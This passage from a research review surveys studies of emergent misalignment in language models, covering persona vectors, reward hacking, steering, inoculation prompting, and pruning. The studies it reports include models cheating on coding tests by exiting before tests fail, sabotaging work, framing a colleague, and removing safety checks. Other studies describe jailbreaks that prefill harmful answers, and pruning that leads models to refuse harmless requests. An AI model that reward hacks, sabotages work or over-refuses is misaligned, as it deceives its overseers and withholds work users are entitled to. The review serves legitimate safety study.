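(5 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.8) = 3

The apparent rise in sycophancy comes only from the overlap between its direction and the evil direction. A researcher can check for this by measuring the change in activation along (0, 1), the part of the sycophancy direction at right angles to the evil direction. Here that change is 0. If training had moved the activation by (5, 4), the change would be 4, and the overlap could not explain the whole rise.

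Other trait directions overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) found a positive cosine between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless", and suggests that the two traits often occur together in text. In small models, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) found that the sycophancy vector was closest to extraversion, though these results are preliminary. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) removed all overlap by forcing every trait direction to be at right angles to the others, steering became much weaker. The researchers behind persona vectors leave open whether correlated vectors predict that traits will appear together.

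Traits also share attention heads. Izawa and colleagues found three heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B and three in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that contributed strongly to all six traits they studied. These traits included humour and passion as well as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The heads seem to control style in general, so this overlap is not evidence of a special link between the bad traits.

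The flawed-maths data may contain more than one fault, which could easily explain part of the result. A wrong answer stated with confidence is close to a hallucination, so the model may have learned to hallucinate directly from the data. The rises in evil and sycophancy are harder to explain this way, because a wrong sum contains no obvious malice or flattery.

To test whether training on one bad trait changes others, researchers need examples that differ in only that trait. Su and colleagues came close by writing evil, sycophantic and hallucinatory answers to the same user questions. Each trait spread to subjects outside its training data, but in their main comparison they scored each model only on the trait it had learned. The next step would be to score every model on all three traits, after removing any sycophantic answers that also contain invented facts. The experiment would also need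 a model trained on good answers to the same questions, because fine-tuning can change behaviour even when the data contain no faults.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used a similar control. The training replies were rewritten under instructions to add warmth while preserving every factual detail. The resulting models were still less reliable and more sycophantic. If the rewriting followed the instructions, the extra errors did not come from false claims in the data.

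Other results count against the idea that a single disposition causes all bad traits. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on sycophantic examples and found that misalignment rose by less than 5 percentage points. If training on flawed maths raises both sycophancy and evil by changing one disposition, training on sycophancy should also raise evil, unless the examples were too mild to change that disposition much.

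The traits also develop at different times. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from 17 checkpoints, or saved versions, from across the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Base models do not reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers used descriptions of a character called Alex. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The evil vector reached its full steering effect early, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Evil and impoliteness changed in parallel, which suggests they are linked, but sycophancy did not follow them.

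Vectors from these early checkpoints could still steer the finished model, even though the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Fine-tuning on bad examples may therefore use directions that formed long before fine-tuning began. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors taken during most of its pre-training had almost no effect on the finished model.

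Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose a common cause that none of the trait vectors captures. They took 12 facts about recent events and made two datasets for a false version of each. For the first, they instructed a model to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the second, the instruction described a world in which that claim was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning.

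The first method caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, yet the two kinds of data scored about the same on all eight trait vectors. The scores reflected that the data were false but did not predict how much misalignment the data would cause. A better predictor was how strongly the fine-tuned model still represented the true fact, as measured by a truth probe. With the first method, this correlated with misalignment at 0.96. Perhaps a model becomes misaligned when it learns to assert things that it still represents as false. That would be a single cause of several bad traits, but so far the evidence for it is a correlation across 12 facts.

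### Steering after and during training

Anthropic first tried to repair the models after training by subtracting the vector of the unwanted trait. This reduced the trait but also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects.

The alternative, preventative steering, adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength. Suppose the training data fit best when activations move 4 units towards evil. Without steering, the weights have to produce all 4 units. If steering supplies 3 units during training, the weights need to supply only 1, so the model has moved by 1 unit once the researcher removes the steering vector.

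An experiment in Drake and Eberstadt's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account. They steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the bad direction during full fine-tuning, so the weights had to move further towards it to fit the data. Broad misalignment rose from about 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it. Each condition had only one training run.

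Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering with the evil vector on four datasets of harmful or insecure answers. The table gives the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that were misaligned, again from single runs. "Broad" refers to answers to general questions, and "narrow" to answers to questions like those in the training data.

| Training data | Broad, no steering | Broad, with steering | Narrow, no steering | Narrow, with steering |
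|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Broad misalignment fell by an average of 96.6%. In the three advice datasets, the evil vector also kept the model from fully learning the bad advice. It didn't limit learning of insecure code in this way, so the model could learn to write vulnerable code without becoming broadly misaligned.

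Anthropic's summary shows that steering against a vector reduces its own trait, but it does not state whether suppressing one trait lowered the other two. Adding only the evil vector during training on flawed maths would help explain why the three traits rose together. Separately learned faults would be an unlikely explanation if this prevented all three traits, and a single disposition would be unlikely if it prevented only evil. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for general roles reduced sycophancy about as well as vectors made for that purpose, which is some evidence that a vector can affect traits it was not built for.

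Preventative steering caused little or no loss on MMLU. In a preliminary test, the researchers also added the evil vector while training on correct medical advice. The steered model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 68.8 without steering and 72.4 before fine-tuning. But MMLU scores can stay nearly the same even when a model is seriously damaged. When Izawa and colleagues steered two models, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths that made the models' writing incoherent.

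Kaczér and colleagues found that steering with the evil vector greatly impaired reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Training on maths problems normally raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the vector at strength 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%. A likely reason is that the steered model writes too few good answers to learn from. In ordinary fine-tuning, where the data supply the answers, the vector did not impair learning on two harmless tasks.

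Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes an unwanted direction during training instead of adding it. For a direction v of length 1, the change is:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The activation then has no component along v, so training cannot reduce the error by changing the activation in that direction at that layer. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. However, CAFT required a sparse autoencoder for each model and a person to interpret the features.

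In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in nine experiments where the training data taught both a wanted trait, such as answering in French, and an unwanted one. Including a wanted trait matters because a method that prevented all learning would also prevent misalignment. On average, preventative steering was among the better existing methods at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one, and CAFT was not. However, the confidence intervals were too wide to rank the methods firmly.

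### Adapters for five personality traits

*Persona Cartography* (2026) changes traits through a model's weights instead of its activations, using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that researchers can add to a model, scale or combine. The study trained two adapters for each of the five standard traits in personality psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), one to raise the trait and one to lower it. In Llama-3.1-8B, every adapter changed its target trait most but also affected others.

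Lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests, and raising it made jailbreaks less successful, which does not fit a simple link between agreeableness and over-compliance. Raising it also made the model refuse more harmless requests, but combining the adapters for higher agreeableness and higher conscientiousness kept the protection against jailbreaks with little extra over-refusal. The study's definition of agreeableness includes altruism as well as trust and compliance, so concern for others may have outweighed any greater willingness to comply.

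*Persona Cartography* also shows why such experiments need a neutral control. One adapter had the same kind of training, but with instructions not to change any of the five traits. It still changed how often the model wrongly apologised when a user objected to a correct answer, almost as much as the adapter for higher agreeableness did. Without this control, the researchers could have attributed the whole change to agreeableness.

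### The Assistant axis

Several bad traits might also appear together because a model stops acting as its default character. After pre-training, a model can imitate many kinds of character, and later training teaches it to act as a helpful assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), some of them Anthropic researchers, looked for a direction along which to measure how far a model has moved from this default. They studied three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

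Lu and colleagues asked each of three models to play 275 roles, including an engineer, a ghost and a demon, and calculated the average activation for each role. The direction along which the roles varied most was similar in all three models. Fantastical characters were at one end, and roles such as reviewer and consultant were at the other, near the default assistant. They define the Assistant axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over all the roles.

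Models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when users asked for help with code or writing, but drifted away in emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature. To test the effect of this drift, the researchers had models play a role in one turn and gave them a harmful request in the next. The correlation between a model's position on the axis and how often it gave a harmful answer had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15 to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. But models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

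Moving a model away from its assistant persona may therefore make several bad traits possible without determining which appear. This could partly explain why several traits rose together after training on flawed maths. But Lu and colleagues moved the models with prompts, conversations and steering, so their results do not show that bad training data works the same way.

They also developed a repair called activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls below a threshold τ on the axis:

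h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. An activation with a projection of 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the projection up to 5. An activation with a projection of 7 gives min(2, 0) = 0 and stays the same.

Before capping, jailbreaks that told the model to adopt a persona succeeded 65 to 89% of the time. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the results on new tasks could be worse.

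## Testing whether narrow bad training acts through one internal direction

Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether one internal change can cause many faults, because training on one narrow fault produces a model with many. If different kinds of bad training all push a model along the same internal direction, removing that direction should repair all the resulting models. Most of the experiments used open-weight models, though OpenAI's researchers could also examine GPT-4o's internals.

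### Which kinds of training cause it

Betley and colleagues' figure of 20% for GPT-4o comes from eight questions that they selected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf) notes that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 20% to 65% when the questions resembled a coding task. Percentages from studies that used different questions are therefore hard to compare.

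Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in their tests, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The researchers suggested that the model generalises from the malicious intent implied by the original data. The result of the second control is less clear in smaller models. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

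Training on data other than bad code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, which they defined as intent to harm or control people, or support for illegal or unethical acts. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not have this effect. The results were similar in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so a loss of trained refusal cannot explain them.

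Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so this training gave the model no examples of malicious text, but it still became broadly misaligned in several subjects. This suggests that the model already had some representation of a bad character that training could draw on.

### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by making a program exit before any test can fail. In November 2025, Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to do this on the company's own coding tasks also became misaligned in other situations. The models first learned about possible hacks, either from the prompt or from synthetic documents added to their training, and were then trained on tasks where the hacks earned rewards. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious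 Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the result as strong and consistent misalignment, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors.

Outside researchers have had mixed success in reproducing this. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried it at the UK AI Security Institute on four open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to cheat when given hints about the hacks, but misalignment was inconsistent. The most misaligned of these runs averaged only 4.0 to 6.4% for misalignment. One 7-billion-parameter model that had learned about the hacks from documents reached 12.8%, mostly because it framed a colleague for a legal violation 65% of the time in one test.

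In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

Wang and colleagues found that a model that learns to cheat can also hallucinate more without becoming openly malicious. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests, and also studied an o3-mini model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but both more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they did not have, and more often removed safety checks when this would help them with a task. The GPT-4o model also invented more facts about events after its training data ended, though the o3-mini model did not.

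### Features for bad characters

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to see what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They trained the autoencoder on the model's middle-layer activations on pre-training text. For each feature, they calculated how much its average activation on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning on bad data, and took the 1,000 features with the largest increases. They then steered the original model with each of these features and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

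The most powerful feature was called "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and it is also active on jailbreaks that use role-play. Adding this feature's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activation also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

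These results suggest that emergent misalignment involves more than one feature, however. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice, and different features produce different faults. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors. Steering with a satire feature did cause factual errors. Yet the toxic persona feature also made GPT-4o invent more facts about events it could not know about. Perhaps getting a fact wrong and answering an unanswerable question have different causes, as Cheang and colleagues' two kinds of hallucination would suggest.

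The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways. Models trained on insecure code were less likely to give incorrect answers than those trained on bad advice, and more likely to mention a desire for control. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which kinds they showed.

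In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open-weight models and again found features for jailbreak personas and sarcasm, along with others for deception and manipulation. Steering with a single feature made an aligned model give up to 62% misaligned answers, or brought a misaligned model's rate of such answers almost back to its original level. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning had also weakened features for the model's identity as an assistant, which fits with Lu and colleagues' finding that models give more harmful answers as they move away from the Assistant end of their axis.

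### One direction in several models

Soligo and colleagues looked for a common direction more directly in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average activation on misaligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, while ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Models trained on different datasets also had very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

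Nadaf compared how fine-tuning shifted the activations of three Qwen2.5-14B models, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The similarity between the shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matched size. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that within individual models, fine-tuning shifted activations on the training prompts and on test questions in moderately to strongly similar ways. This could help explain why narrow training has broader effects.

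Fine-tuned models may also share attention heads. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B on the same three kinds of advice. They copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads they tested ranked in the top five for all three models. Each pair of models shared seven of their top ten heads, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance.

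They then did the reverse, replacing the outputs of each misaligned model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers on nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

| Training data | No change | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
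| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Restoring the selected heads reduced misalignment without making the answers less coherent, and worked much better than restoring random heads from the same layers. But 11 to 23% of answers were still misaligned, so these heads are only part of the mechanism. All the answers used to find the directions came from the medical model, which may also have made the three models look more alike.

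These experiments show that one failure mode can have much the same mechanism after training on different datasets, but not that hallucination and sycophancy share a mechanism in an ordinary model. The three datasets are also similar in form, since in each one users ask for advice and receive bad advice.

### Where the common direction breaks down

The best evidence against a universal direction comes from models trained on data in another format. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted misalignment directions from several versions of Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. In Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, close to what Soligo and colleagues had found. But the direction for insecure code had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 with the financial direction and −0.04 with the medical one.

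Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%, more than three times the original rate.

It may seem odd that removing a direction almost at right angles to the medical one should matter at all. Let v be the direction that drives misalignment in the medical model and u the insecure-code direction, both of length 1. After u is removed, the activation's component along v is:

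h′ · v = h · v − (h · u)(u · v)

Suppose that h · v is 2, h · u is 30 and u · v is −0.04. Removing u changes the component along v to 2 − (30 × −0.04) = 3.2, an increase of 60%. A small negative cosine can have a large effect if the activation has a large component along u. It is not known whether this happened in Olmo. Removing u may instead have disrupted something necessary for good behavior, and the comparison did not include removing a random direction.

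The format of the data explains part of the difference between directions. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code without changing its content, the new direction had a cosine of 0.46 with the original. Code versions of datasets also caused less misalignment than advice versions, by 52.5% on average. A direction found by subtracting aligned from misaligned answers could therefore reflect format as well as behaviour. Ying and colleagues' warning about ordinary cosines also applies, since directions that look unrelated may still vary together on real data. The ablation result is stronger evidence because it tests the direction's effect on the model.

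Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads more to prompts that resemble the training prompts. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's activation space before any bad training. After training, prompts farther from that average tended to produce less evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

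They also compared models trained on insecure code with models told to be evil in a system prompt. The fine-tuned models misbehaved less on prompts further from the training data, but on average the prompted models showed almost no such relationship (−0.75 compared with −0.08). They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. But the same pattern could appear if a model learned a bad persona and adopted it more readily when a prompt resembled the training data.

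Some of Nadaf's results suggest that code and advice are not entirely separate. Nadaf gave the original Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations between the two runs defined a small set of directions, or subspace, for each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). These subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. So the original model represents a reckless speaker in similar ways across all four domains, even if training on insecure code does not always push it along those directions.

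A draft posted on an online forum goes further than Li and colleagues and argues for several independent mechanisms. It compares six directions from versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The average direction for bad medical advice is at 100.2° to the average for profane or malicious answers, which the draft calls stylistic misalignment. The projection of a medical direction onto the space of the stylistic ones has a length of 0.236, which means a shared variance of 0.236², or 5.6%. Steering vectors from the author's own models kept 57 to 64% of their original effect on another group's models, but that group's vectors kept only 12 to 15% of theirs on the author's models.

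This is weak evidence for independence. The draft is unfinished and contradicts itself. Its introduction describes a shared component that accounts for 60 to 80% of the similarity, but its results reject any shared core. The directions come from comparing harmful prompts with neutral ones, so they may partly represent the subject of the prompt. It would also be surprising for the stylistic directions to work so well on models trained to give bad advice if they were unrelated to bad advice. The two groups' models differed in training data, training method and the strength of the original effect, so any of these could explain the difference in transfer.

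According to Dubiński and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, found that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct directions, and that models learn the broad one by default during fine-tuning. A model can therefore learn to give bad medical advice without becoming generally malicious, but ordinary training tends not to produce that result.

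### Removing the direction

Ablation worked better during fine-tuning than after it. When Nadaf removed the reckless-speaker subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. When Nadaf removed the reckless-speaker subspace only after training, while the model answered questions, misalignment fell by 36% (confidence interval 17 to 52%). The model may have learned other ways to produce the same behaviour, or the later intervention may have been weaker.

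Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which was giving bad medical advice. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0, so the method did not separate the narrow lesson from the broad one. The loss may be less clear-cut than it appears, because Nadaf scored both behaviours on the same alignment scale, and anything that improved the answers in general would lower both scores.

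Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the misalignment out of the weights after training, and none worked. After one of these edits, the same small push along the subspace brought the misalignment back. Other researchers have had more success pruning weights before the bad training begins.

### Retraining on a few good examples

Retraining looks much more effective at first. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was one ambiguous answer. When they used the same amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned. Good examples from an unrelated subject therefore worked almost as well as good code, as expected if a shared disposition had caused the broad misalignment.

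On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some kinds did not return to their original level. The narrow fault, writing insecure code, also lasted longer than the broad ones. At the end of retraining, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such repairs hold when a question resembles the original bad data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat. After this, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to the usual questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, but still made up only 0.41% of the total.

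Far more misalignment remained when the good and bad examples were mixed in one dataset. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o's misalignment stayed below 0.4% on the usual questions. With the Python prompt, it was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the code was insecure. In another experiment, a fifth of the training recipes were poisonous, all of them for fish. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

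MacDiarmid and colleagues had the same problem with their cheating models. After safety training on chat, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

Looking inside the model might reveal some of this hidden misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that their toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, although they found no misalignment with their test questions at that level. Dubiński and colleagues trained on data with 5% insecure code and found misaligned answers when they asked for Python strings. The feature may therefore have reflected a real change that the ordinary questions missed, although nobody has tested both the feature and the Python string requests on the same model.

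### Describing the task differently

Another repair, called inoculation prompting, keeps the bad answers in the training data but changes the apparent reason for them. During training, researchers add an instruction that requests or permits the bad behaviour, then leave it out when the model is in use. Cheating that the developer has allowed is not evidence of a bad character, so training on it is less likely to generalise to other bad behaviour.

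MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this method reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90%. Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Their prompt stated that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case, and the resulting models were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. The models still cheated, so the method prevents one fault from spreading to others without removing it. It may not always work, since Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

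Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same idea before reinforcement learning began. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

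Even when inoculation works, prompts similar to those used in training can bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after training it on the educational version of the insecure code data. It seemed aligned on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the user claimed to be preparing materials for a class. In the same test, only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned.

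In a more extreme case, they trained GPT-4.1 on a small number of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, when a question used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. When training included an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character, the model almost never did this without the prompt, but did it nearly 100% of the time when the researchers used the prompt again. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger the persona. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar problem with an invented word that marked the bad training data. Prompts containing the word raised misalignment, often even when they negated it.

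The way the training data are produced affects how much misalignment remains after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, with an inoculation prompt, to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the prompt after training, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, training on written reasoning as well as answers reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned from their own answers and reasoning, which may be one reason inoculation worked well for them. But they tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so the 75 to 90% reduction does not show what would happen if a user wrote something similar to that prompt.

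## Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Researchers can also look for a shared mechanism in a model's individual weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B for weights that matter for answering harmful requests but little for other tasks, and set them to zero. They then tested whether different kinds of harm depend on the same weights, and whether emergent misalignment also depends on them. They published the work in April 2026 and later revised some of its claims.

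### Choosing the weights

Safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests, so the researchers disabled refusal in a copy of each model and collected its answers to 412 such requests. For each answer they calculated the loss, L = −log p(answer | request), which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. The importance score of a weight W is:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

They average this score over all the examples. The derivative ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes the weight by −W, so the loss changes by about −W × ∂L/∂W, which is −I.

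Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2. The score is −0.1, so removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10% less likely. If the derivative were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and removing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. The researchers therefore select only weights with strongly negative scores.

Many of these weights also help with ordinary tasks. To protect useful abilities, the researchers scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions and answers. This time they ignored the sign, because a weight with a large effect in either direction could be important. They then took the set difference:

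pruned weights = top weights for harmful answers − top weights for harmless answers

If weights A, B and C rank highest for harmful answers, and B and D for harmless ones, the researchers set A and C to zero.

The final set of pruned weights is about 0.0005 to 0.001% of a model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters. Three to seven neurons in Llama-3.1-8B contain about as many weights, but the pruned weights are spread over many layers.

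The protection step probably excluded many weights in Llama. The initial list for harmful answers contained 0.004% of the model's weights, or about 320,000. If the final set was within the stated range, at least three quarters of these were also important for harmless instructions. Harmful answers would then depend mostly on weights that ordinary use also depends on, and the method would isolate only the rest.

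The researchers tested many settings for the length of each list and chose the one with the highest TriviaQA accuracy that kept a measure of harmfulness below 0.1. As with the hallucination neurons, a good TriviaQA score after pruning is therefore not independent evidence that the weights are specific to harm.

### How far harmful answers fell

The main test used 150 harmful requests from a separate collection, HEx-PHI. An automatic classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how willing the model was to help and how specific its information was. The researchers used several kinds of jailbreak to get past ordinary refusals. In the hardest test, they disabled refusal and supplied the opening of a harmful answer.

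In that test, pruning lowered Llama's average score from 0.67 to 0.35. After pruning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.13, but the 32-billion-parameter one scored 0.46. Results were better on requests from AdvBench, which had also supplied the examples for selecting weights. There, pruning could reduce harmfulness by 82 to 95% while lowering TriviaQA accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. The difference suggests that some of the benefit does not carry over to new requests, although the two sets of results are not fully comparable because the AdvBench figures use the best settings for a given loss of accuracy.

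Pruned models that could still refuse usually went back to refusing, even when the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer. When the researchers disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text, such as one letter repeated many times. They still answered trivia questions coherently, so the damage was fairly specific to harmful subjects.

Pruning random weights of similar size, in the same numbers from each part of the network, had almost no effect on harmfulness or ability. Pruning the next-ranked weights instead of the top ones reduced harmfulness, but by less. The top weights therefore matter most for harmful answers, but there is no sharp boundary between them and the rest.

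### Different kinds of harm share weights

To test whether different kinds of harm depend on the same weights, Orgad and colleagues selected weights using one category of request and tested the pruned model on another. They removed any request that belonged to both categories. For example, they would not use a request for malware that steals personal data to select weights for a test on privacy violations.

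Pruning the weights for malware substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. In almost every pair of categories, pruning the weights for one strongly reduced the other. The weights for different harms also overlapped substantially, but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia questions.

The pruned weights may support compliance with the kinds of request that safety training teaches a model to refuse. They are unlikely to represent a single subject, since malware and hate speech have little in common, or to support compliance in general, since the protected examples show a model complying with harmless instructions.

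This shared mechanism is spread across many layers of the network. Disabling refusal in only five to seven consecutive layers worked as well as disabling it throughout the model, but pruning weights in a similarly small range was never enough to suppress harmful answers. In the two Qwen models, even pruning weights in half of the layers was less effective than pruning them in all layers.

### Refusing harmless requests

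General ability fell only slightly on most tests, but the pruned models became worse at following instructions, partly because they refused more harmless requests. The researchers tested for these refusals with questions about legitimate financial advice, which resemble requests that models learn to refuse, such as help with insider trading. The table gives percentages before and after pruning.

| Model | Long answers | Apologies | Refusals |
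|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 → 12.1 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.7 → 93.3 | 0 → 73.0 | 0 → 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8 → 89.7 | 0 → 45.9 | 0 → 0.5 |

Llama refused most of these questions after pruning. The Qwen models usually apologised and then answered, which is a much smaller problem for users.

Another pruning method had a similar drawback. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly each weight contributed to unsafe and safe answers, and removed about 3% of the parameters in Mistral-7B, at least 3,000 times the share that Orgad and colleagues removed. Unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.17%, but over-refusal rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and a general quality score fell from 8.07 to 7.13. In two larger Mistral models, over-refusal rose by about 8 percentage points.

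Pruning also made models refuse more often when asked to discuss harm. Orgad and colleagues asked models to explain why a request was harmful, without answering it. After pruning, the refusal rate rose from 50% to 100% in Llama and from 1% to 99% in Qwen2.5-14B. When the researchers wrote the start of the response to get past these refusals, both models could still give reasonable explanations, though average quality on a scale from 1 to 5 fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen.

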